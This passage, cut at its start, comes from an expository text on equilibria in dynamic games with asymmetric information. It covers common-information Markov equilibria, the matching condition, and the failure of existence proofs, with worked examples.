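| State 1 | 0.33 + 0.53 = 0.87 | 0.33 + 0.57 = 0.90 |

Player 1 should therefore choose the opposite of the state. In state 1, the current costs are equal, so the future cost determines the choice. Player 2's best response is to choose the opposite of the signal, which costs 1/3 on average, while copying the signal would cost 2/3. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium, with expected total costs of 47/60 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2.

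To see why the method works in general, suppose everyone else uses a belief-based strategy, which depends on the public past only through the common belief. A player then has no reason to use any other detail of the public past. The next common belief depends on the action the player takes, but not on what the player would have done with different private information. Each type can therefore choose its best action separately, as in an ordinary one-period game with private information.

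Combining the stage equilibria gives a belief-based equilibrium of the full game. Nayyar and colleagues call it a common information based Markov perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means that play depends on the past only through a current state, which here is the common belief. In a finite game, every stage game has a BNE if players may randomise, so such an equilibrium exists. As with complete information, the earlier stages still have equilibria whichever later equilibria are chosen.

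The method also reduces computation, because the number of stage games to solve grows at most exponentially with the number of stages, while the number of complete strategies can grow doubly exponentially. In the example, only three common beliefs are possible at any stage after the first, however long the game lasts.

### Linear games with Gaussian noise

*Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to games with continuous states and actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, plus normally distributed noise. The paper keeps the assumption that beliefs do not depend on strategies, which it describes as making common information "rich enough" that the players cannot deceive each other.

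The common belief is then a normal distribution, with a mean and a covariance matrix. The covariances do not depend on what anyone observes, so players can calculate them for every stage before the game starts. Players update the mean with a fixed linear formula as public information arrives. If costs are quadratic, they can then find their strategies by solving linear equations, working backwards from the last stage. The resulting equilibrium is unique if the players' reactions to each other are weak enough at every stage. When each action is a single number, it is enough that the product of the slopes of the two players' best responses is less than 1 in absolute value.

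Other Nash equilibria may still exist. In a two-stage example, each player sees a noisy signal of a number and chooses an adjustment to it. At stage two, player 2 sees both earlier signals and adjustments, receives a new signal and makes a final adjustment. Both players want the final number to be close to zero, but each also wants to keep their own adjustments small. If y₁ and y₂ are the first signals and u₁ and u₂ the first adjustments, the common belief about the number at stage two has mean (y₁ + y₂)/3 + u₁ + u₂ and variance 4/3. Player 2's best final adjustment is minus half of their updated estimate. Working backwards then gives u₁ = −(5/59)y₁ and u₂ = −(9/59)y₂.

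Gupta and colleagues construct a continuum of other equilibria by letting player 2 add a penalty to the final adjustment:

λ × (player 1's actual adjustment − player 1's planned adjustment).

For each λ except one, some first-stage plans make this a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 follows the plan, the penalty is zero and the threat adds nothing to player 2's cost. Compared with the backward solution, a very large λ lowers player 2's expected cost from about 2.14 to 2.01 and raises player 1's from about 1.85 to 2.20. (The paper gives 2.092 and 1.832 for the backward solution, but these figures omit the cost of the first adjustments.) But if player 1 departed from the plan, player 2 would do better to drop the penalty, so the threats fail the one-step test and backward induction excludes them.

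The threats are possible only because player 2 sees player 1's adjustment. If the players share their signals but not their adjustments, beliefs depend on strategies, yet the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium can therefore exist when beliefs depend on strategies, even though backward induction no longer has a fixed set of beliefs to start from.

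## When beliefs depend on strategies

Dora and Karl play rock-paper-scissors in two stages. Dora chooses in stage one and hides her choice. Karl chooses in stage two, and then they compare. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw.

Suppose everyone assumes that Dora picks each option with probability 1/3. Karl then expects 0 from each of his options, so all three are best replies. If he picks Rock, Dora's continuation values in the stage-one game are 0 from Rock, 1 from Paper and −1 from Scissors, so her only equilibrium choice is Paper.

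Both stage games now have an equilibrium, but Paper for Dora and Rock for Karl is not an equilibrium of the full game, because Karl would do better with Scissors. He chose Rock because he assumed Dora was mixing evenly, but she plays Paper.

We could try again, using Dora's new choice as the assumption. The table shows what happens.

| Assumed choice for Dora | Karl's best reply | Dora's best choice against that reply |
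|---|---|---|
| Even mix | Any; say Rock | Paper |
| Paper | Scissors | Rock |
| Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Scissors | Rock | Paper |
| Even mix | Any; say an even mix | Any, including an even mix |

After the first row, the calculation cycles forever. Dora's equilibrium choice can match the one everyone assumed only in the last row.

The only equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly. Each player can secure an expected payoff of 0 by mixing evenly, so in any equilibrium both get exactly 0 and no reply earns Karl more. If Dora plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, Karl expects s − p from Rock, r − s from Paper and p − r from Scissors. These payoffs add up to 0 and none can be positive in equilibrium, so all are 0 and r = p = s = 1/3. The same argument applies to Karl's strategy.

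If Karl could see Dora's choice, he would win every time. Dora would get −1 whatever she did, so any choice of hers could be part of an equilibrium. With complete information, any equilibrium of a later stage can be part of an equilibrium of the whole game. When Dora's choice is hidden, it matters which of his equally good replies Karl uses, because Dora is willing to mix evenly only if he does too.

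### The circle

In 2015, Ouyang and colleagues described the difficulty as a circular dependence. Strategies determine beliefs through Bayes' rule, and beliefs determine which strategies are best, so neither can be worked out before the other. In the games of Nayyar and colleagues, beliefs do not depend on strategies, so one can work out the beliefs first and then the strategies.

The warranty game has the same circularity, but it is easier to deal with. In every row below, the buyer declines a machine without a warranty.

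| Assumed warranty rates (sound, faulty) | Chance that a machine with a warranty is sound | Buyer's response to a warranty | Seller's best rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.75 | Buy | 1, 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | Decline | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Buy | 1, 0 |
| 0, 0 | Bayes' rule gives 0/0; suppose 0.5 | Decline | 0, 0 |

Only two pairs of rates satisfy the matching condition, (1, 0) and (0, 0). Insuring a faulty machine never pays. If the seller sometimes insures a sound machine, a warranty therefore proves that the machine is sound. The buyer then always buys a machine with a warranty, so the seller should insure every sound machine.

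A bad assumption does little harm in the warranty game, because repeating the calculation once gives a profile that matches. In hidden rock-paper-scissors, repeating it doesn't help unless Karl happens to choose the even mix.

### When players signal

Whether signalling occurs depends on who cares about the private information. Ouyang and colleagues call a fact "payoff relevant" to a player if the player's expected payoff from now on depends on it directly, with everything else held fixed. They distinguish four environments:

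| Whom the private information affects directly | Does signalling occur? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its holder, now and later, but no one else later | Yes | A firm's own production costs |
| Others later, but not its holder now | Perhaps | Cheap talk |
| Its holder now and others later | Perhaps | The warranty game |
| Nobody from the next stage on | No | The games of Nayyar and colleagues |

Signalling occurs even when the information affects only its holder, because it helps other players predict what the holder will do. Vasal (2018), in *Sequential decomposition of dynamic games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, describes a game in which two players repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a public good. In numerical solutions, players accept a lower payoff today to mislead each other about their private information, so that the other will not free-ride on them later.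 The more the players value the future, the harder their actions are to interpret, but both still soon learn most of what the other knows.

The "yes" in the first row seems slightly too strong. A low-cost firm and a high-cost firm might charge the same price, and a rival would then learn nothing from it.

In cheap talk, a player with private information sends messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. The messages can be informative if the speaker gains by being understood, but there is also an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative. Both outcomes are also possible when the information affects its holder now and other players later. For example, the seller in the warranty game reveals whether a machine is sound if only sound machines have warranties, but not if no machine has one.

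Players don't need to form beliefs about information that won't affect anyone's payoff. They can still use irrelevant facts to coordinate, as with the threats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ouyang and colleagues don't count this as signalling, because it doesn't pass private information from one player to another.

Dora doesn't signal in this sense either, since Karl sees nothing before he chooses. Vasal uses the word more broadly, for any situation in which beliefs about something that affects payoffs depend on strategies, which would include hidden rock-paper-scissors. Under either definition, the circle arises because Karl's belief depends on the strategy he attributes to Dora.

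### The theorem

In *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023) prove that stage equilibria form an equilibrium of the full game if they satisfy the matching condition. Their model has finitely many stages, states, signals and actions. The state changes with the players' actions and chance. At each stage, every player receives a private signal, and there may also be a public one. Players don't see each other's actions unless a signal reveals them.

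This is more general than the authors' 2015 model, in which players saw each other's actions, each player knew their own part of the state exactly, and the parts evolved independently given those actions.

The theorem involves five steps:

1. Choose a conjectured profile σ of belief-based strategies.
2. Work out the update rule that goes with σ. After each public observation, Bayes' rule gives the next common belief, on the assumption that the players are following σ. If the observation was impossible under that assumption, the rule makes every combination of state and private information equally likely.
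3. Work out the continuation values of σ. They are 0 after the last stage. At an earlier stage t, if π is the common belief and s is player i's private information, the value to player i is

V at t (π, s) = expected value of [current payoff + V at t + 1 (next common belief, next private information)],

where everyone uses σ at stage t.

4. For each stage and each common belief, set up the stage game. Its payoffs are the expression in square brackets. Find a BNE of this game, and call it σ̂.
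5. If σ̂ = σ at every stage, then σ is a BNE of the full game.

In step 4, players may choose any strategies, but the update rule and the continuation values still come from σ. If σ̂ differs from σ, the stage games no longer describe the same course of play. In hidden rock-paper-scissors, the stage-two game is built on the assumption that Dora mixes evenly, but she plays Paper in the solution of the stage-one game.

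The common belief in step 2 is really a list of beliefs, one for each player, and everyone can calculate the whole list. They calculate player i's belief by assuming that the others follow σ but that i has chosen each action with equal probability.

This allows for players who knowingly depart from σ. Suppose σ has Dora always play Paper, but she plays Rock. If her belief about her own choice came from σ, it would give Rock a probability of 0, and she couldn't use Bayes' rule to update on what she actually did. With equal probabilities, Rock starts at 1/3, and Dora's knowledge of her own choice raises it to 1, as it would from any other positive probability. Karl still believes that Dora played Paper, because he has no way of knowing otherwise.

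### The proof

Suppose all players except i follow σ. Their actions depend only on their private information and the common belief, and the update rule is now fixed, so player i faces a one-person decision problem. The situation at each stage consists of the state, everyone's private information and the common belief. The next situation depends only on the current one, i's action and chance.

Player i can't see the whole situation, but i's private information and the common belief together contain everything useful that i knows about it. A standard result on decisions with partial information then implies that i has a best reply to σ that depends only on these two things. This reply is a belief-based strategy, so to show that i has no profitable departure, it is enough to check belief-based ones.

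We work backwards from the last stage. At this stage, σ is a BNE of the stage game, so i's part of σ is a best reply to the others' part. V is therefore the most that i can earn there.

Suppose we have already shown that V at t + 1 is the most that i can earn from stage t + 1 onwards. Whatever i plans to do from stage t, the total is then at most

expected value of [current payoff + V at t + 1].

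Because σ̂ = σ at stage t, player i's part of σ maximizes this expression when the others follow σ. The maximum is V at t by definition, so V at t is the most that i can earn from stage t onwards. Repeating the argument back to stage one shows that i cannot gain by changing strategy at any number of stages. The same holds for every player, so σ is a BNE of the full game.

The proof needs the matching condition for two reasons. First, the continuation values are calculated from σ, so they equal the most a player can earn only if σ is itself a best reply. Second, σ̂ consists of best replies to σ̂, while players' beliefs are based on the others following σ.

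Both parts of the proof fail in the first row of the rock-paper-scissors table. If Dora mixes evenly and Karl plays Rock, her value is 0, but she could earn 1 by playing Paper. Karl's value is also 0, but if Dora switches to Paper, he earns −1.

Vasal gives a similar proof for perfect Bayesian equilibrium and relates it to the one-step deviation principle. As in the games of Nayyar and colleagues, each type of a player can choose its best action separately. The other players interpret an action according to the conjectured profile, which doesn't change when one player deviates from it.

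### Why an equilibrium in every stage game isn't enough

Ouyang and colleagues point out in their Remark 5 that having a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in every stage game does not establish an equilibrium of the full game. The two claims differ in the order of "for every" and "there is".

Once we have chosen σ, each stage game is an ordinary finite game with fixed beliefs and payoffs, so it has a BNE by Nash's theorem. We therefore know that

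for every σ, there is a σ̂ that is a stage-wise equilibrium given σ.

The theorem asks for something stronger:

there is a σ that is a stage-wise equilibrium given σ itself.

In the first statement, σ̂ may change whenever σ does, so it may never equal σ. For example, a rule could assign 1 to every number from 0 to 1/2, and 0 to every number above 1/2 up to 1. This rule never assigns a number to itself.

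If the rule allowed any answer at 1/2, then 1/2 could be its own answer. Hidden rock-paper-scissors works this way. When Karl believes Dora is mixing evenly, all his strategies are equally good, and he can choose the one that makes her willing to mix evenly.

Ouyang and colleagues say in their Remark 7 that the equations for the continuation values may have no solution, and Tang and colleagues give a two-stage game, played by Alice and Bob, that has no belief-based equilibrium. The usual existence proof doesn't apply here because continuation values can jump when beliefs change slightly.

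The full game still has an equilibrium in such cases because, as Vasal notes, every finite game has a PBE if the players never forget what they have seen and done. But the players' strategies may have to depend on details of the past that the common belief leaves out.

The theorem's condition is also stricter than necessary for a BNE. The proof requires best replies at every possible common belief, including beliefs that never arise when the players follow σ. A belief-based profile can therefore be a BNE even if it does not meet the condition at one of those beliefs.

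### Finding the strategy and the update rule together

The theorem can be used to check a complete conjectured profile, but guessing one for the whole game would be laborious. The 2015 algorithm of Ouyang and colleagues works backwards through the game and handles the circular dependence between beliefs and strategies one stage at a time.

Suppose we have the continuation values for stage t + 1 at every possible common belief. For each common belief at stage t, we look for a strategy profile for that stage and an update rule. The update rule must follow from the strategies, and the strategies must be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the stage game that uses the update rule. We then record the continuation values and go back another stage. After reaching stage one, we go forward through the game to find which beliefs actually arise.

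Ouyang and colleagues compare the difficulty of each step with that of finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a two-stage game. Vasal states that the total work grows linearly with the number of stages, rather than doubly exponentially.

The choices made at later stages still matter. If we record Rock as Karl's reply to an even mix, no strategy for Dora will match at stage one. We would have to go back and replace Rock with an even mix.

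Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with two devices that share a communication channel for two stages. Each device can store one packet of data and may transmit it or wait. If exactly one device transmits, the packet gets through and both devices receive a payoff of 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and both devices keep theirs. A new packet arrives at each device with probability 1/2 at the end of every stage. If the device still has its old packet, it loses the new one and its payoff falls by 2, so keeping a packet reduces its payoff by 1 on average. Both devices see who transmitted, but neither sees whether the other has a packet.

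Suppose the other device transmits with probability q in stage two. For a device with a packet, the expected payoff is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q from transmitting and q − 1 from waiting. It should therefore transmit if q is less than 2/3.

A device's belief about q depends on the strategy assumed in stage one. Suppose each device starts with a packet with probability 1/2. If a device with a packet always transmits, a silent device had none, and the chance that it has one in stage two is 1/2. If devices never transmit, silence gives no information, and the chance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, because the device may have had a packet already or received one.

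The authors solve the game numerically for different starting beliefs. When both devices start with probability 1/2, we can check by hand that always transmitting is a solution. Unless the packets collide in stage one, both devices transmit in stage two whenever they can, and stage two is worth 0 to a device with a packet and 0.5 to one without. After a collision, both devices know that the other has a packet. Each then transmits with probability 2/3, and stage two is worth −0.33 to each. The table gives the payoffs of a device with a packet in stage one, with the current payoff followed by the continuation value.

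| Action | Other device has no packet | Other device transmits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmit | 1 + 0.25 | −1 − 0.33 | −0.04 |
| Wait | −1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | −0.5 |

Transmitting is better, so the resulting strategy matches the assumed one. The strategy of never transmitting fails the same test. If the other device always stays silent, transmitting earns 1 now and waiting earns −1, and the continuation values also favour transmitting.

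### After a public surprise

The 2023 theorem gives a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the full game. That equilibrium may not be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because of the belief that step 2 assigns after an observation that is impossible under σ.

Suppose the seller of the used machine can't take out a warranty but can apply for a public certificate. Applying costs 1, and only a sound machine can pass. Let σ be the profile in which the seller never applies and the buyer always declines. A certificate is impossible under σ, so the update rule makes a sound machine and a faulty one equally likely after a certificate. At these odds, buying is worth −1, so the buyer declines, and the seller would only lose 1 by applying. The profile satisfies the matching condition and is a BNE.

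But a certificate proves that the machine is sound, regardless of what anyone assumed about the seller. A buyer who saw one would gain 4 by buying. In a PBE, the buyer must therefore buy any certified machine, so the seller of a sound machine applies for a certificate and nets 3 − 1 = 2.

Ouyang and colleagues note that their theorem holds whatever belief the rule assigns after an impossible observation. Like the earlier threat to report the seller, the buyer's plan for a certified machine does not lower the buyer's expected payoff at the start of the game, because the seller never applies for certification. More generally, an observation counts as impossible for a player only if it cannot occur while the others follow σ, whatever that player does, so a bad plan for it cannot stop the profile from being a BNE.

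The authors' 2015 paper avoids the problem by restricting beliefs after a surprise. For each public record, they calculate a "signalling-free" belief from the rules of the game and the actions taken, without drawing conclusions from the players' reasons for taking them. If this belief gives a state probability 0, the common belief must do so too. In the example, this rules out a faulty machine with a certificate. With this restriction, their method produces a PBE.

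No such result exists yet for the general model with hidden actions, and the question remains open. If there are no public observations, everyone can predict from σ how the common belief will change, and there are no public surprises. Bayes' rule then always applies to the common belief, and the 2023 theorem does give a PBE. The even mixes of Dora and Karl are an example.

### Teams

Players who have the same payoffs form a team. Team members can signal too, and their beliefs also depend on their strategies, but they can choose a strategy and its interpretation together.

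Suppose the seller and the buyer in the original warranty game are two branches of one company and care only about their total payoff. Selling a sound machine is now worth 3 + 4 = 7, and selling a faulty one is worth 3 − 6 = −3. A warranty still costs 1 for a sound machine and 4 for a faulty one. If the seller never takes out a warranty and the buyer always buys, the company's expected payoff is (7 − 3)/2 = 2.

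Now suppose the seller starts to put warranties on sound machines. A buyer who doesn't know about the change still considers both conditions equally likely and buys every machine. The company pays for some warranties and gets nothing in return, so its expected payoff falls to (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5. But if the branches agree on the change, the buyer can choose to buy only machines with a warranty, and the expected payoff rises to 6/2 = 3.

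Vasal sets out the team's calculation and the game's calculation for the same model. In simplified form, if γ stands for everyone's strategies at one stage and F is the update rule, a team chooses γ to maximise

expected value of [current payoff + V(F(π, γ, new public observation))].

In a game, each player chooses only their own part of γ, and the expression becomes

expected value of [current payoff + V(F(π, γ̃, new public observation))],

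where γ̃ is the conjectured equilibrium. A player's departure changes the actions but leaves γ̃ in the update rule, because the others don't know about it. The strategies that the players find must then equal γ̃.

A finite team problem always has a best plan, and Vasal proves that the team can do equally well with belief-based strategies. No member can improve on such a belief-based plan alone, so it is an equilibrium. Such a team therefore always has a belief-based equilibrium, whereas a game with conflicting payoffs may have none.

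Teams also need only one common belief. Ouyang and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that team members have no incentive to deviate from the agreed strategies, so everyone can interpret public information in the same way. Players in a game do have such an incentive, so the common belief must include a separate belief for each player.

However, a plan can meet the matching condition without being the team's best. In the company example, the condition holds for the plan worth 3. It also holds for the plan worth 2, because neither branch can improve that plan on its own.

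## Why the existence proof fails across stages

In Tang and colleagues' game, Alice's state starts as 1 or −1 with equal probability, and only she sees it. In stage one she keeps the state or reverses its sign. Bob sees her choice and pays her a small bonus ε if she keeps the state. In stage two Bob chooses Left or Right without seeing the state. He pays Alice 2 if he chooses Left and the state is now 1, 1 if he chooses Right and the state is now −1, and nothing otherwise.

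The game is finite, so it has an equilibrium, but it has no belief-based equilibrium. Three questions about existence are easy to confuse here:

| Question | What we fix in advance | Does a solution always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Does one finite stage game have a BNE? | The conjectured profile σ, and with it the beliefs and continuation values | Yes |
| Does the finite full game have an equilibrium? | Nothing | Yes |
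| Can the matching condition hold at every stage at once? | Later play, as a function of the common belief | No |

The usual proofs for the first two questions rest on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The third question loses one of the theorem's conditions.

### Kakutani's theorem

Let S be the set of all strategy profiles. For each profile x in S, let Φ(x) be the set of profiles in which every player uses a best reply to x. An equilibrium is a profile x that belongs to its own set Φ(x). Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists under three conditions:

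1. S is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. Convex means that S contains every mixture of any two of its members.
2. For every x, Φ(x) is non-empty and convex.
3. Φ has a closed graph. If the profiles x₁, x₂, … approach x, and best replies y₁, y₂, … to them approach y, then y is a best reply to x.

In a finite stage game with σ fixed, a profile is a list of probabilities, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities, so an action that is best at every profile in a sequence is still among the best at the limit. All three conditions hold, which proves Nash's theorem.

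The proof for the full game has an extra step, because Bayes' rule has to apply after every history. Reinhard Selten's idea was to suppose that players sometimes make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues outline a proof that treats each player as a separate agent for each thing the player might know, and requires every agent to play every action with at least some small probability δ. Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium of this restricted game. As δ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a sequential equilibrium in Kreps and Wilson's sense, which is therefore a PBE.

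In this proof, Bob's reply to each history is a separate part of the profile, so it stays the same when Alice's strategy changes slightly. In the stage-by-stage method, Bob's reply is a function of the common belief. A slight change in Alice's assumed strategy moves that belief, and Bob's reply may then switch from one action to another. If it does, Alice's continuation values jump, and the third condition can fail.

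### The jump in the channel game

The two devices that share a communication channel show how this happens. In the second and last stage, a device with a packet should transmit if the other device transmits with probability below 2/3.

Suppose the common belief gives device 2 a packet with probability 0.5. Device 2 then transmits at most half the time, so device 1 transmits whenever it can. Device 2's best reply depends on the belief about device 1:

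| Belief that device 1 has a packet | What device 2 does with a packet | Value to device 1 with a packet | Value to device 1 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Transmits | 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Transmits with any probability k | 1 − k | k/2 |
| Above 2/3 | Waits | 1 | 0 |

Device 1 knows whether it has a packet, but its value jumps from 0 to 1 as the belief that it has one rises past 2/3, because device 2 then waits. Stage two has only one equilibrium on each side of 2/3, so no choice of equilibrium can remove the jump. At exactly 2/3, Ouyang and colleagues let device 2 wait.

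Now go back to stage one, where each device has a packet with probability 1/2. Suppose device 2 transmits whenever it has one, and let r be the assumed probability that device 1 does so. If device 1 is silent, the belief that it has a packet in stage two is

(0.75 − 0.5r) / (1 − 0.5r),

which equals 2/3 when r = 0.5. The belief about device 2 will be 0.5 whether or not it transmitted, unless the packets collide. With a packet, device 1 therefore expects the following total payoffs:

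| Assumed rate r | Belief after silence | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from transmitting | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.69 | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 | −0.04 | 1 |

The best rate is 1 for r = 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, but it is 0 at the limit, r = 0.5. The graph of the best rate against r is not closed, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

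Despite the jump, this game has profiles that satisfy the matching condition. If everyone assumes a rate of 1, the best rate is 1, which gives the solution in which both devices always transmit when they can. If everyone assumes a rate of 0, the best rate is 0, and the devices take turns. Device 2 transmits in stage one and waits in stage two, while device 1 does the reverse. But if the best rate were 1 for assumed rates below 0.5 and 0 for all others, no assumed rate would equal the best rate.

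### A player who picks the beliefs

One way to look for a solution in spite of the jumps is to add a player whose only task is to choose the beliefs. In the channel game, this bookkeeper chooses a number x, the belief about device 1 after silence, and receives

−(x − the belief that Bayes' rule gives)².

The bookkeeper does best by choosing the correct belief. The devices take x as given, so finding a strategy and a matching update rule amounts to finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium with one more player. But the payoffs still jump when x crosses 2/3, so Nash's theorem does not apply to the enlarged game.

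Barelli and Meneghel (2013), in *A Note on the Equilibrium Existence Problem in Discontinuous Games*, prove that an equilibrium exists in some games with jumps. Their condition, continuous security, concerns every profile that is not an equilibrium. Near each such profile, we must be able to set a target payoff for each player that meets two requirements:

- Each player has replies that reach the target at every nearby profile. These replies form a convex set that varies with the profile and has a closed graph.
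- At every nearby profile, at least one player's current strategy falls short of the target and is not a mixture of strategies that reach it.

Roughly, near each profile that is not an equilibrium, some player must have an improvement that still works after small changes in what everyone does. If the strategy sets are also closed, bounded and convex, the game has an equilibrium.

Whether the channel game meets this condition depends on what device 2 does when the belief is exactly 2/3. Suppose device 2's stage-one strategy is fixed and it waits in stage two at that belief. At the profile with r = 0.5 and x = 2/3, device 1's target can be at most −0.04, because it can secure no more than that when x is slightly below 2/3. But when x is 2/3 or slightly more, device 1 already earns about 0.23 by transmitting half the time, and the bookkeeper may be exactly right. No player falls short of its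 target, so the condition fails, even though the game has equilibria elsewhere.

If device 2 instead transmits with probability 13/24 at a belief of 2/3, waiting and transmitting are worth the same to device 1, so the troublesome profile is an equilibrium. At any other profile with x = 2/3, the bookkeeper's belief is wrong and correcting it is a lasting improvement, so the condition holds. The theorem therefore applies only if we choose the right stage-two reply, and backward induction fixes that reply before it reaches stage one.

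We could postpone the choice by carrying all the later equilibria back to stage one. This closes the graph but creates two other problems. First, the continuation values may have gaps. If both devices are known to have packets in stage two, there are three equilibria, with values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1/3, −1/3). None gives both devices 1/2, the average of the first two, so the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires may be missing. Second, two histories that lead to the same belief may need different later equilibria, which belief-based strategies do not allow.

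### The conjecture and the counterexample

Ouyang and colleagues (2015) call their solution a common information based perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE). It is a strategy profile and an update rule that together form a PBE. Each player's action depends on their own current state, any public state, the common belief and the signalling-free belief, which is calculated without considering the players' reasons for acting. The researchers' backward algorithm finds such an equilibrium if it can solve for the strategies and the update rule together at every stage and for every possible belief, but the theorem behind it does not guarantee that a solution exists.

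*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) develops a closely related concept, structured PBE. Players see their own types and everyone's past actions, but their strategies depend only on the common belief and their own current type. If a player takes an action that the strategies give zero probability, the others learn nothing from it about that player's type and update their belief only for the type's usual changes. *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2016) extends the method to games without a last stage. A single equation then describes play in every period, but its solution still has to match the strategies that the update rule assumes.

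Ouyang and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in one class of games, which includes cheap talk. In these games, actions don't affect how the hidden states change, and a player's private information affects only other players' payoffs. In the equilibrium they construct, everyone ignores their own private information. A player's best action is then the same whatever they know, and nobody can gain by signalling because the other players don't respond to signals.

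They conjectured that an equilibrium also exists in their general model, and they gave a sufficient condition for it. A game has a belief-based equilibrium if it has a PBE in which players with the same private history always act the same way after any two public histories that produce the same beliefs. They conjectured that every game in their model has such a PBE.

Tang and colleagues disproved the conjecture with Alice and Bob's game. In its only equilibrium, Bob has the same belief about Alice's hidden state after either of her two possible actions, but he must choose his first option, Left, with probability 1/3 − ε if she keeps the state and 1/3 + ε if she reverses it. With any other probabilities, Alice would not be willing to randomise in both states. The signalling-free belief doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is 1/2 in both.

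Economists had earlier found an example of non-existence in games where each player has a fixed private type, and they proposed using the limits of approximate equilibria instead.

Tang and colleagues identify a further class of games in which belief-based equilibria do exist. The class is defined by a graph with an arrow from one player to another if the first player's state or actions directly affect the second player's payoffs, state or public signals. Players belong to the same group if they can reach each other by following arrows. An equilibrium exists if every group has only one player or contains only players whose states become public after each stage. A player whose state stays private then has nothing to gain or lose by revealing it, because the players who can use that information cannot affect that player in return. Alice and Bob's game is outside this class. They form a group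 of two, since Bob's payoff depends on Alice's state and Alice's payoff depends on Bob's action, and Alice's state stays private.

### Vasal's existence theorem

Vasal (2020) states in *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* that every game in his finite-horizon model has a structured PBE. Alice and Bob's game fits this model. Alice's hidden state is her type, which changes with her action, and Bob has only one possible type. Both see all past actions. The model requires everyone to act at every stage, but we can give an idle player moves that have no effect. Since their game has no belief-based equilibrium, the theorem is false.

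Vasal's proof has four steps:

1. Require every strategy to give each action at least a small probability δ.
2. Keep only the belief-based profiles, in which players act in the same way after any two histories that produce the same common belief. The proof states that this set is closed and bounded.
3. Apply Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem, an extension of Kakutani's, to the best replies within this set.
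4. Let δ shrink to zero and take a limit of the resulting equilibria.

The proof is sound up to the point where it uses continuity, after the first step. When every action has positive probability, Bayes' rule never gives 0/0, so beliefs and payoffs change continuously with the strategies.

The second step fails because the set of belief-based profiles is not closed. Suppose Bob holds a belief of 0.33 after one of Alice's actions and 0.34 after the other, and replies differently to them. This profile is belief-based. If Alice's strategy changes gradually until the two beliefs coincide, while Bob's replies stay the same, every profile along the way is belief-based except the last, where Bob replies differently to the same belief.

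The fixed-point theorem also requires the set to be convex, and it is not. Suppose Bob replies differently to Alice's two actions, and his reply to each action is the same in two profiles. In one profile, Alice's first action gives Bob the higher belief, and in the other, her second action does. Some mixture of the two profiles then gives him the same belief after both actions. He still replies differently to them, so the mixture is not belief-based.

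The fourth step has a similar gap, since beliefs that differ for every positive δ may coincide in the limit. But in Alice and Bob's game, the proof fails earlier. Both players use each of their actions with positive probability, so for a small enough δ the game has the same unique equilibrium as before, which is not belief-based.

Vasal notes that payoffs in the individual stage equations can be discontinuous, as numerical solutions show, and tries to avoid this by working with the full game. There appears to be no published correction or reply.

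### A similar failure without private information

Continuation values can also jump when everyone sees everything, if players choose from a continuous range. Harris (1990), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, gives an example with three stages and two players in each:

1. Two punters, A and B, choose amounts a and b between 0 and 1. Both greyhounds in a race receive an injection of size s = a + b.
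2. The greyhounds, C and D, choose their finishing times, between 0 and 1.
3. Two referees each name a winner.

Punter A gets 1 − a if both referees name C, and −1 − a otherwise. Punter B gets 1 − b if both name D, and −1 − b otherwise. Each referee's payoff is the finishing time of the greyhound they don't name, so they name the faster one. Of the two referees' decisions, only the first referee's affects the greyhounds' payoffs. The winner gets twice its own time, and the loser gets 1 − s(1 − its own time). Each greyhound wants to run slowly, but not so slowly that it loses.

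If s is positive, the greyhounds randomise. Each finishes by time x, for x between 1/2 and 1, with probability

(2x − 1) / (2x − 1 + s(1 − x)).

Any time in this range then gives a greyhound an expected payoff of 1. A tie has probability 0, so the referees always agree, and each greyhound wins half the time. The punters get −a and −b, so each wants to spend as little as possible.

If s = 0, both greyhounds finish at 1/2. The referees are then indifferent, but they have no random result to coordinate on. If they independently name C with probabilities p and q, punter A gets 2pq − 1 and punter B gets 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1.

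No positive a can be part of an equilibrium, because A would do better by halving it, and the same is true of b. If a = b = 0, each punter must get at least 0, because a punter who got less could make a tiny injection and get almost 0. This requires both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be at least 1/2, which is impossible. The game therefore has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The failure depends on the continuous range of injections. If the smallest positive injection were 0.01, the referees could both name C in a tie. Punter B would then pay 0.01 to have a proper race, and A would pay nothing. With a continuous range, B would always prefer to pay a smaller positive amount.

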